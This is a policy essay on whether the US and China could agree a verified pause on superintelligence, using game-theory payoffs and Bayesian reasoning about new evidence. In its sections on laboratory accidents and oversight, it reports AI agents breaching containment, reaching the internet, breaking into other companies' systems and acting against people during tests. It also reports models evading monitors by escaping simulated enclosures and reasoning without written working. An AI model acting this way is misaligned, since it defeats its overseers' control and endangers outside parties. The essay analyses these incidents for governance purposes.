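The administration hasn't dismissed catastrophic risk altogether. It rolled back much of the U.S. work on AI governance and attacked attempts at international coordination, but Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that government work continued on cybersecurity and alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Officials apparently accept that failures in these areas could endanger national security. But no official has published a probability of catastrophe, and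 in Papenhausen's example the country is in a different game at 5 percent than at 15 percent.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

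An American law can't bind Chinese developers. A legislator who supports limits on AI growth may think them worth having even if China races, or may expect them to reduce the American lead only slightly. A draft bill is therefore evidence of its sponsors' views, not the government's. If a bill passed, the legal power it gave would matter more than what it showed about the government's views, because a president who wanted to pause would need the authority to stop American companies.

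### Chinese warnings and Chinese plans

Xi Jinping's public position is nearly the opposite of Trump's. In April 2025 he told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI brought unprecedented risks, and he called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 he asked for shared international rules and technical standards. In Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control.

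China's account of the leaders' September meeting in Washington included the statement "AI must be kept under human control". Lonergan compares it with a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. People might endorse the Chinese statement because they worry about machines launching missiles or because they worry about a superintelligence escaping from its developers, but only the second worry is a reason to stop building superintelligence.

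An essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, November 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

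The essay is somewhat better evidence than a summit speech. Party officials read *Qiushi* to learn how the leadership wants them to think, so its editors have less reason to write to influence Washington. The essay suggests that people near the top of the party consider p, the probability of catastrophe, worth discussing. That does not mean they would give up the technology, and the editors may be warning of danger to prepare readers for tighter control at home. Lonergan points out that China sees AI as a risk to the party's security as well as to international security. That concern could raise China's estimate of the harm from an uncontrolled system, but it could equally lead to censorship and licensing with no limit on capabilities.

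Chinese plans are more competitive than Chinese speeches. The latest five-year plan tells the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. But much of the effort goes into using AI rather than racing to superintelligence. The State Council's "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aimed for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. This emphasis supports Rendall and colleagues' doubt that China was determined to build superintelligence first.

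China's chip purchases also suggest that its leaders expect a long competition. Bessent described a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as Chinese companies tried to develop their own chips, and he thought those companies were probably many years behind. If Chinese leaders believed that the next year or two would be decisive, they would presumably want every chip they could get. Buying few makes more sense if they are preparing for a long competition and worry that Washington could cut off their supply.

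There are other explanations, however. Bessent has an interest in presenting American policy as a success, and Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad until the new rules curtailed the practice. They could also copy others' work. Before the leaders' May meeting in Beijing, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, as Axios reported in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). A shortage of chips also makes China's intentions harder to read, because a country that can't run the largest projects looks restrained whether or not it wants to be.

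### The companies ask to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier". Wagman (2026) explains in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that Amodei proposed action inside the leading companies, then among companies and governments, and finally across the world, including China. The plan included placing independent evaluators inside the companies. The heads of several rival companies soon supported a slower pace.

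Wagman, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, thinks the global level is by far the hardest and may determine whether the other two levels can work. Each government would want to be confident that the other's developers had slowed down too.

The companies' statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do, and weaker evidence of what either government wants. Placing evaluators inside a laboratory would show what it is doing, but would reassure Beijing only if Beijing trusted the evaluators.

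The call came less than two weeks before Xi was due at the White House. Fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026).

### What the leaders agreed

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials held the first of these in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, as Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Having the same negotiators handle AI and tariffs might help, because either government could offer trade concessions in return for restraint on AI. This would change the other's payoffs without a threat.

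During Xi's state visit later that month, the two leaders agreed to make the dialogue a regular one and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both leaders preferred that term, while the Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference matters because a pause would require the two sides to agree on a definition of what they were pausing.

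The channel is also vaguely defined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that in mid-November the public statements still left out who would staff it, which incidents a government should report, and what either side should do after an alert. Bessent expected the next talks to cover pre-release checks on advanced systems, but China's summary did not mention such checks. The governments had promised another exchange by the end of November but had not announced a separate date for it.

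In Shenzhen the leaders also reached an understanding on military AI. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should carry out major military actions autonomously. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how this would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety management, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific mechanism.

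None of this limits AI development. A state could race to superintelligence and still keep every promise made in Shenzhen, as long as a human approved its military operations. Lonergan finds that the September measures include no enforcement or verification and would not change the balance of AI power. She compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent and accidents less likely to escalate.

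Willingness to set up such a channel is weak evidence of a government's preferences, because even two states in a deadlock would want to avoid mistaking each other's runaway programs for attacks. The channel could still affect a later decision to pause. If one government used it to report a serious loss of control, the danger would be closer to common knowledge.

The next test is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi are due to meet again with tariffs still unsettled. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip restrictions among the strains on the relationship.

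### What surveys can add

Surveys of researchers show widespread concern, but the answers depend on how the question is worded. In the late-2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent. They asked another group how likely the same outcome was to result from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The second event is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely. In Papenhausen's example, this difference in wording is enough to move the median answer from a prisoner's dilemma to the border with an assurance game.

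Another question in the same survey was closer to a choice between R and P. Researchers chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affected all projects equally. About 35 percent chose slower progress, 27 percent the current speed and 38 percent faster progress. So these researchers disagreed about whether slowing down would be better, even when they assumed that no one would cheat.

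The American public is more inclined to slow down. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac University poll in September, 73 percent said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Chinese respondents are generally more enthusiastic about AI. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China and 39 percent in the United States agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. But the Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, and a question about products has little to do with superintelligence.

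Poll answers have no consequences for the people who give them, and the public doesn't decide whether to pause in either country. Chinese leaders don't even face competitive national elections. More importantly, these questions don't mention the rival country. A respondent who answers "too fast" might want the United States to slow down alone, to slow down with China, or just to have better rules. Pollsters would learn more by asking whether the respondent's own country should stop if inspectors confirmed that the other had stopped, and then whether it should stop if the other had not. Ideally, they would put both questions to officials.

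### How each government seems to rank the outcomes

Aumann's argument about promises implies that both governments have a reason to talk about restraint whatever they plan to do, especially China, which is behind and would have more to gain from an American halt.

A calculation shows how little such talk should count. Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, and that 95 percent of governments in an assurance game would call for joint control of AI, compared with 80 percent of those in a prisoner's dilemma. Hearing China make that call would raise the probability of an assurance game only from 50 to 54 percent. If China instead admitted foreign inspectors to its largest data centres, which perhaps 40 percent of governments in an assurance game and 5 percent of those in a prisoner's dilemma would do, the probability would rise to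 89 percent. The percentages are invented, but inspections would still be stronger evidence than talk if they were somewhat different.

Neither government has sent a costly signal of this sort. The record supports only part of a ranking.

| Comparison | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Is racing better than pausing alone (P > S)? | Very probably. It continues to race and restricts chips to protect its lead. | Very probably. It continues to develop AI and has not offered to stop alone. |
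| Is a joint pause better than a joint race (R > P)? | Unclear. Trump rejects global rules, but has not publicly answered an offer of a verified pause with China. | Possibly. Xi asks for joint control, but has not proposed a pause. |
| Is a joint pause better than racing alone (R > T)? | Unknown. "Whoever wins AI wins" suggests not. | Unknown. The *Qiushi* essay gives a reason for it, but no commitment. |

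The first row is evidence against harmony and chicken, because in both games a state stops even if its rival races. The record doesn't show which of the other three games applies. Trump's statements fit a deadlock or a prisoner's dilemma more easily than an assurance game. If US preferences match either of the first two, China's preferences won't be enough to produce a pause.

The chip trade suggests instead that both governments may still be undecided about superintelligence. The United States sold powerful chips to its rival, and China bought few of them. Both acts make sense in a long commercial and military competition, but neither fits the belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world. Governments that don't believe this may not have thought much about the danger of superintelligence either. In that case, their present conduct is a poor guide to what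 they would do if they came to believe in both the dominance and the danger.

### Is restraint already rational?

Analysts looking at the same record disagree about which game the two countries are playing. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. In Fortune (2026), Boris Babic and Brian Wong describe AI competition as a stag hunt in which the reward for cooperating is partly avoiding dangerous mistakes and partly gains from commerce. Two countries could secure both without stopping any AI development. A commentary on China-US Focus instead describes a prisoner's dilemma and blames it on the US policy shift from slowing AI to accelerating it.

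Martin and Kelly's conclusion needs qualifying because a state can choose only its own restraint, not its rival's. In an assurance game, restraint is the better choice only if the state is confident enough that its rival will also hold back. Martin and Kelly's second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argues that developers can work under constraints that outsiders can verify and audit. If that is right, the two governments could build the confidence they lack. But neither is currently on record as trying to verify a limit on development, and even if restraint is rational for a state, its leaders may not see their interests that way.

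### Would China accept second place?

If a pause began today, the United States would be ahead. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to use the threat of "throttling" China's AI development to bring about a mutual slowdown.

Their premise changes R, the payoff from a joint pause, which most of the models set equal for both sides. Suppose a joint pause that preserves the American lead is worth 0.3 to the United States and −0.3 to China, and the other payoffs are Papenhausen's. The threshold for an assurance game then falls from 10 to 7 percent for the United States but rises to 13 percent for China. Between 7 and 13 percent, the United States would honour a pause if it trusted China to do the same, but China would break the pause even if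 it trusted the United States to honour it.

Throttling also affects how much confidence each state needs. The table assumes that the danger is 20 percent, that throttling cuts China's chance of winning a two-sided race from 50 to 20 percent, and that a state that races alone still wins.

| Kind of pause | Confidence China needs | Confidence the United States needs |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the two equal | 44% | 44% |
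| Preserves the American lead | 53% | 38% |
| Preserves the lead, and the United States would throttle China in a race | 31% | 50% |

The threat makes China readier to pause because China would gain less from racing. It makes the United States less ready to pause because racing against a constrained rival is more attractive. Under the calculation, China would also need less confidence that the United States would pause, but the threat may reduce that confidence by convincing Beijing that Washington wants to win rather than pause.

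At a lower level of danger, throttling could persuade China to agree to a pause but not to keep it. If the danger is 3 percent, an even race is worth −0.27 to China, slightly more than permanent second place. Throttling lowers the value of the race to about −0.85, so China would then prefer the pause. But it would still get 0.7 by breaking the pause and racing alone, so the threat of throttling turns a deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma.

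It is uncertain how far Goldstein and Salib's premise holds. The five-year plan and the effort to replace American chips suggest that Chinese leaders do not intend to stay behind. But China lived for decades with a nuclear arsenal far smaller than the American one, because its leaders thought a few hundred warheads were enough to deter an attack. It might likewise accept a smaller share of computing power if the arrangement protected it from coercion. An offer to share medicines and other benefits of AI would also raise China's R, without the hostility of a threat.

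### A pact without trust

Wagman argues that governments could reach an agreement while continuing to distrust each other. She wants them to agree in advance on which warning signs would trigger a slowdown or pause, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of AI development. The signs could include AI systems doing a fast-growing share of AI research by themselves, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. Specified work would then slow or stop before a system reached a dangerous capability.

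Agreeing on a line is attractive because groups in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments did well when they knew where disaster began and badly when they did not. But the students in those experiments lost their money if they missed the threshold, whereas a state that crossed a line drawn by diplomats might suffer nothing. Wagman therefore also wants cheating to be detectable and to have consequences serious enough to make compliance worthwhile. Her experience is in the international effort against money laundering and terrorist financing, where she chaired Israel's authority.

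What her plan requires depends on which game the states are playing. With Papenhausen's payoffs and a danger of 5 percent, a state gains 0.5 by breaking a joint pause. If inspectors would catch it half the time, the penalty has to be at least 1, as much as a state gets for winning the race. If the danger is 20 percent, no penalty is necessary, and inspections only have to make each government more than 44 percent confident that the other has stopped. The two governments could sign the same treaty in either case, but in the first they would also have to be willing to punish a great power severely.

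The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) makes a more modest proposal, that the two countries make the race safer without slowing it. It argues that the United States has a security interest in this even if it doesn't trust China or share its best models. The dialogue and the incident channel fit this proposal better than they fit Wagman's pact. Both governments have so far agreed to measures that are useful while the race continues, and neither has yet publicly asked the other what it would take to stop.

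## Evidence that could change the game

New evidence could change the game between the two governments, since both may still be undecided about superintelligence. Whether it would favour a pause depends on what it shows.

### Four things evidence can change

In Papenhausen's model, a government weighs the probability of catastrophe (p), the value of winning (W), the value of losing (L) and its confidence that the rival will pause. The table starts with p at 20 percent and payoffs of 1 for winning, −1 for losing and −9 for catastrophe, then changes one input at a time. The crossover is the value of p above which the game is an assurance game.

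| What the evidence changes | Crossover | Confidence a state needs before it should pause |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting point) | 10% | 44% |
| The danger rises from 20 to 30 percent | 10% | 26% |
| Winning is worth 2 instead of 1 | 18% | 86% |
| Losing is worth −2 instead of −1 | 10% | 55% |
| The rival looks likelier to pause | 10% | 44% |

Evidence about the rival changes neither number, but it may raise a government's confidence that the rival will pause above the 44 percent it needs. Evidence about the value of winning has the largest effect in this example. If winning turned out to be worth twice as much, the states would still be in an assurance game, but each would need to be 86 percent confident that the other would pause.

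### How strong must a warning be?

Suppose a government puts the probability of catastrophe at 3 percent, well below the 10 percent at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. To see what would raise its estimate to 10 percent, we can treat the danger as a yes-or-no fact: with the methods people will have, whoever builds superintelligence either will or won't lose control of it.

Imagine 1,000 worlds that look the same to this government. The danger is real in 30 of them and absent in 970. Suppose a certain kind of laboratory accident would happen in 72 percent of the dangerous worlds and 20 percent of the safe ones, or about 22 dangerous worlds and 194 safe ones. A government that sees the accident knows it is in one of these 216 worlds, so its estimate of the chance that the danger is real should rise from 3 percent to about 10 percent.

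The accident moves the estimate this far because it is 3.6 times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not. This number is called the *likelihood ratio*. An accident with a 7.2 percent chance if the danger is real and a 2 percent chance if it is not would have the same effect. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. Here the odds go from 3:97 to about 1:9.

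| Starting estimate | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 10% | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 18% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 111 | 222 |
| 1% | 11 | 22 |
| 3% | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 2.1 | 4.2 |

The right-hand column is a better guide to whether a pause would happen, because at about 18 percent, an even chance that the rival will pause becomes enough for a state to pause too.

Weaker findings can add up. Two independent findings that are each 1.9 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't have a combined likelihood ratio of about 3.6. Ten articles about one accident count as one finding, and three accidents with the same cause may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

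If the accident could have happened and did not, the government should lower its estimate from 3 percent to about 1.1 percent, because an accident would have raised the estimate.

### Accidents in the laboratories

On 20 September 2026 an AI agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet, although OpenAI had meant to block its access. The company stopped the run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI said its safety case, a structured argument that the work was safe enough, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet" (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days (Radar Digital, *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, 2026).

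OpenAI had already stopped some training for two weeks during the summer, after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI adopted then. Automated monitors should raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and staff must pause the run unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In September the alarm came within 15 minutes.

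The September accident should probably not change a government's estimate of p very much. One of the two safeguards in OpenAI's argument failed, but the other worked, and agents that look for ways around restrictions may be common even in a world where people will eventually learn to control such systems. If the accident had a 95 percent chance of happening in dangerous worlds and a 70 percent chance in safe ones, it would raise an estimate of 3 percent to only 4 percent. An accident that the monitors missed, or that staff could not stop, would be much stronger evidence.

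State television and the Beijing newspaper 北京商报 (Beijing Business Today) both reported OpenAI's pause, so the Chinese government could hardly have missed it. The newspaper's article, *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), called it the company's second halt in three months. It presented the pause as a warning about agents that overstep their limits and did not suggest that it was a trick.

Such coverage brings the accident closer to common knowledge than a secret briefing would. American officials can read the Chinese newspapers, and Chinese officials can read the written testimony on AI agent incidents that METR's president, Chris Painter, gave to the US Senate on 30 September. But each side learns only that the other has heard about the accident, not how much it changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

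Evidence of danger could also make China keener to race, if officials in Beijing concluded that American companies were careless. Suppose China puts the danger from its own project at 5 percent, and a string of American accidents raises its estimate for the American project from 5 to 20 percent. China would still gain 0.5 by racing alone, so the game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. But its gain from joining a race that the United States had already started would rise from 0.95 to 1.55, because finishing first would now also prevent an American disaster.

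The best reply to this reading is that the accidents were not confined to one company. The same Chinese article describes three cases in which Anthropic's models acted on outside systems during tests, and reports that Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had an accident too. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI's agents took sustained action against real people during a test, and that AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had improved its security.

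Haste is a less convincing explanation when a government institute that specialises in safety makes the same kind of mistake as a company in a hurry. But all these organisations are Western, and a similar disclosure by a Chinese developer would do more to persuade Beijing that the problem lies in the technology.

### Can people still oversee the systems?

Accidents depend partly on luck. Tests can give more direct evidence of whether people will be able to control stronger systems. In December 2026, AISI published results on one part of that question in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which studied how easily a monitor can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both.

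Many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI models are reportedly weakening. One is that models have needed to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, which gives a monitor something to read. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article by the technology desk of the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网科技), reports that without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes.

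The institute also told models to break out of simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models.

Estimating a probability of catastrophe from these figures requires care. The tests show what models can do when told to, not how often they would do it unprompted. The researchers tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to take part. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated behaviour. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

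In May 2026 the institute predicted that oversight would get harder, and it then tracked whether this happened. Taylor and colleagues report that some of the properties weakened faster than they had expected. The timing makes the research more persuasive, because a forecast that came true within seven months is harder for a sceptic to dismiss than a result that nobody predicted.

Phoenix's article brought the findings to Chinese readers the morning after the report came out. Chinese officials could doubt a British institute because Britain is an American ally. But the article notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported similar declines in their own models, and a company gains nothing commercially by admitting that its newest product is harder to oversee. Chinese researchers can run the same kinds of test on Chinese models. If they got the same results, their government would not need to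 trust British or American sources.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended. That is not enough to estimate p, but it is evidence against a government's putting p near zero on the assumption that engineers have the problem under control.

### Scientific reports for many governments

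An international assessment could give two governments the same account of the evidence at the same time. The closest thing to one is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts worked on the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominated advisers.

The United States and China can both read the AI report, but that is not enough to make its conclusions common knowledge between them. The United States declined to endorse the second edition, so China knows that American officials have access to the findings but not whether they accept them. The report has no procedure like that of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where governments approve the main summaries line by line and so each knows what the others have agreed to.

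It also gives no agreed probability of catastrophe. It reports that the experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of advanced AI, so one reader could come away with an estimate of 3 percent and another with 20. A report on narrower questions might be more useful. For example, scientists from both countries could state in advance how well a control method should work on the next generation of models, and then publish the result together.

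Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is already rising, making a moratorium more likely. Their evidence includes a March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures, and a YouGov poll in which 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. They are right that governments act on perceptions. But most of the signatories had read the same arguments, so their signatures are far from independent evidence, and Western letters and polls are a poor guide to perceptions in Beijing.

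### Outsiders inside the companies

Companies hold much of the best evidence and cannot publish all of it, because some could help criminals and some is commercially valuable. Anthropic proposes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) to let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. It has given a team from METR nearly the same access as its own staff.

Anthropic gives six independent researchers from METR employee-level access, including company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, an article on a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners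 that regulators place inside large banks.

One of the first results, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), was an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data. METR, which took no payment from Anthropic, concluded that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised the staff.

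Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company explains in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it wanted to take out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Any attempt to convince a rival state would face the same difficulty, because the details that would best show Beijing how close an American company is to superintelligence are often the ones that would help a Chinese company catch up.

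In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026), a critic of the plan, doubts that METR can act as a check even within the United States. Gyges points out that METR has few staff, that some of them have close friends at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts company employees. Anthropic could also end the arrangement whenever it liked, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners.

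Anthropic published its terms a month after this criticism. The terms address the worry that the company could suppress a report, but not the worries about staffing, friendships or authority. METR acknowledged a similar weakness in its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, explaining that any participating company could have withdrawn partway through for any reason.

Other companies may give outside researchers less access. Sam Altman had promised them "employee level" access to OpenAI, but the pilot programme appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants.

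None of this gives Beijing much reason to trust the evaluators. A mixed team chosen by both governments might help if it published only its answers to a few agreed questions, such as whether a project had passed a certain capability level. The companies would still have to trust the Chinese members with what they saw.

### Evidence that a rival has stopped

In the essay that SE Gyges criticises, Dario Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. In the model, the evaluators' reports would raise a government's confidence in its rival but not its estimate of the danger.

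Suppose the United States thinks there is an even chance that China has paused. Inspectors then visit China's known data centres and find no forbidden training. They would find none 90 percent of the time if China had paused, and 20 percent of the time if it had moved the work to a hidden site. The American estimate that China has paused should therefore rise to 82 percent. That is enough for a pause if the danger is 20 percent, and just enough if it is 12 percent. If inspectors were equally likely to find nothing whether or not China had paused, their visit would leave the estimate at 50 percent.

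OpenAI's September pause shows why inspectors would have to go inside data centres. The company halted internal research on its strongest models, but ChatGPT and its other public services kept running, as the Beijing newspaper reported, so the data centres serving customers still needed power and cooling. A satellite might detect that a country had stopped building data centres, but it could easily miss a change in how existing ones were used.

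Inspectors would also need to know what counts as stopping. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show their safeguards work before taking AI past a series of agreed thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company wants the first check to be on how well people can monitor a model, but has left open where the threshold would lie and how a developer would pass.

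The company also published how its models' perplexity scores had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI suggests using it, along with other tests, to judge when a model has reached a threshold. Two governments could use a common scale of this kind to check whether a rival had stayed below a limit. This would work only if inspectors could test the models themselves, since a government that was cheating would not report its best score.

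Developers have already changed their minds about what is safe enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the company announced its September pause, calls for structured safety documents before any such frontier training continues. It admits that these documents cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to make monitoring and coordination easier and to encourage international collaboration. These requests come from one company, and neither government has turned them into an offer to the other.

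### When good news restarts the race

Better safety methods lower p, but this can leave both states worse off if it ends a pause. Suppose two states have paused because they both put the danger at 20 percent, and a new method then lowers it to 8 percent. With Papenhausen's payoffs, a state that races alone now gets 0.2 instead of −1, so racing is dominant again. If both race, each gets −0.72, compared with 0 under the pause.

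This danger is greatest when a method works well enough to tempt governments to race but not well enough to protect them. Just below the crossover, at 9.9 percent, each state loses almost 0.9 in a race, compared with 0.09 at 1 percent.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research favours restraint because companies can keep developing AI as that research advances. The states in Papenhausen's model instead give up superintelligence permanently, so safer technology only increases what they sacrifice.

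A treaty could include that feature. Suppose the two states agreed to wait until the danger had fallen to 2 percent, then build the technology together and split the prize equally. If they did not discount for the delay, the agreement would be worth 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 9, or 0.31, to each. That is more than the 0.2 either could get by breaking away while the danger was 8 percent, so a conditional pause would remain an assurance game even with the method that destroyed a permanent one.

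Reassuring evidence can also be narrower than it seems. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, although METR thinks the models may already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This finding is reassuring about those models but is much weaker evidence about superintelligence, and a government that used it to lower p would be reading too much into it.

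Proof of military value favours racing more directly, and the same event can provide both that proof and a warning about safety. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, they showed that their developer could not fully contain them and that AI agents could penetrate a real company's defences without being told to. A general may pay more attention to the agents' potential as weapons than to the failure of control that may concern a safety researcher.

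If such an event raised a government's estimate of the danger from 8 to 12 percent, that alone would turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. But if the event also raised the value of winning from 1 to 1.5, the crossover would move up to about 14 percent. The game would then remain a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would be more determined to race despite being more frightened.

METR's estimate of faster progress could have the same double effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), thinks METR's report led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. That would leave less time for safety research, which is a reason to pause. But a government that had dismissed superintelligence as science fiction might conclude from the same report that it is achievable soon and worth pursuing.

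In the model by Roussel and colleagues, more certainty about the technology makes a pause harder. If σ, their measure of uncertainty, halves from 0.1 to 0.05, two equal states can sustain a joint pause only if a disaster is at least 2.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times. Mutual racing remains stable until a disaster is 53 times as bad, up from 8.9 times. The exact figures depend on the model's assumption that one state always wins, but they are consistent with the worry that doubt about the technology has been restraining some governments.

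### Warnings from a competitor

A government may see the evidence and still refuse to believe it. Officials whose careers depend on winning the AI race, and companies that expect to profit from it, have more reason to look for flaws in a warning than in good news. Cold War governments interpreted nuclear winter to fit their existing policies, and governments today could do the same with an AI accident.

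It is easier to agree beforehand on what would count as evidence than to argue with this kind of disbelief after the event. In the earlier example, an official who planned to dismiss an accident would also have to explain why a year without one was not reassuring. If scientists from both countries wrote down which test results would alarm them before testing began, their governments would find it harder to change the standard later. Leaders could still ignore the results, but their rivals would see them doing so.

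The suspicion that a warning is a ploy is more reasonable, because a state that wanted to slow its competitor would issue such warnings. Suppose a Chinese official thinks American leaders would warn of disaster 90 percent of the time if the danger were real and 60 percent of the time if it were not. A warning is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so an official who put the probability of real danger at 3 percent should raise it to only 4.4 percent. For a warning to raise it to 10 percent, the official would have to think American leaders would issue one no more than 25 percent of the time if the danger were not real.

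The suspicion is mutual. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that an American moratorium on superintelligence would give China an enormous advantage. It cited a plan by Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, to develop superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Someone who thinks this way would hear a Chinese speech about the risks of AI as an attempt to get America to pause its own development.

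Some warnings are harder to fake because they put the sender at a disadvantage. A company that halts its own training loses time, and OpenAI has described its pause as a competitive disadvantage. But eleven days is a short delay, and a company with a security problem might accept it simply to protect its reputation. A developer also puts itself at a disadvantage by admitting that a new model is harder to monitor. The same is true, to a lesser extent, of officials who address a warning to their own side, as in the *Qiushi* essay, because it may persuade people at home to slow down whether or not the rival does.

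A government that doubts a rival's warning about superintelligence can also test it by asking the rival to accept the limits it recommends. If the rival fears superintelligence, it should be willing to stop under inspection as long as the other side does the same, though it may still worry about exposing military secrets. A state that only wants to slow its competitor would look for a way out, because stopping would mean giving up its lead or its chance of one. Asking carries little risk, since the doubting government does not have to stop until it has seen the answer.
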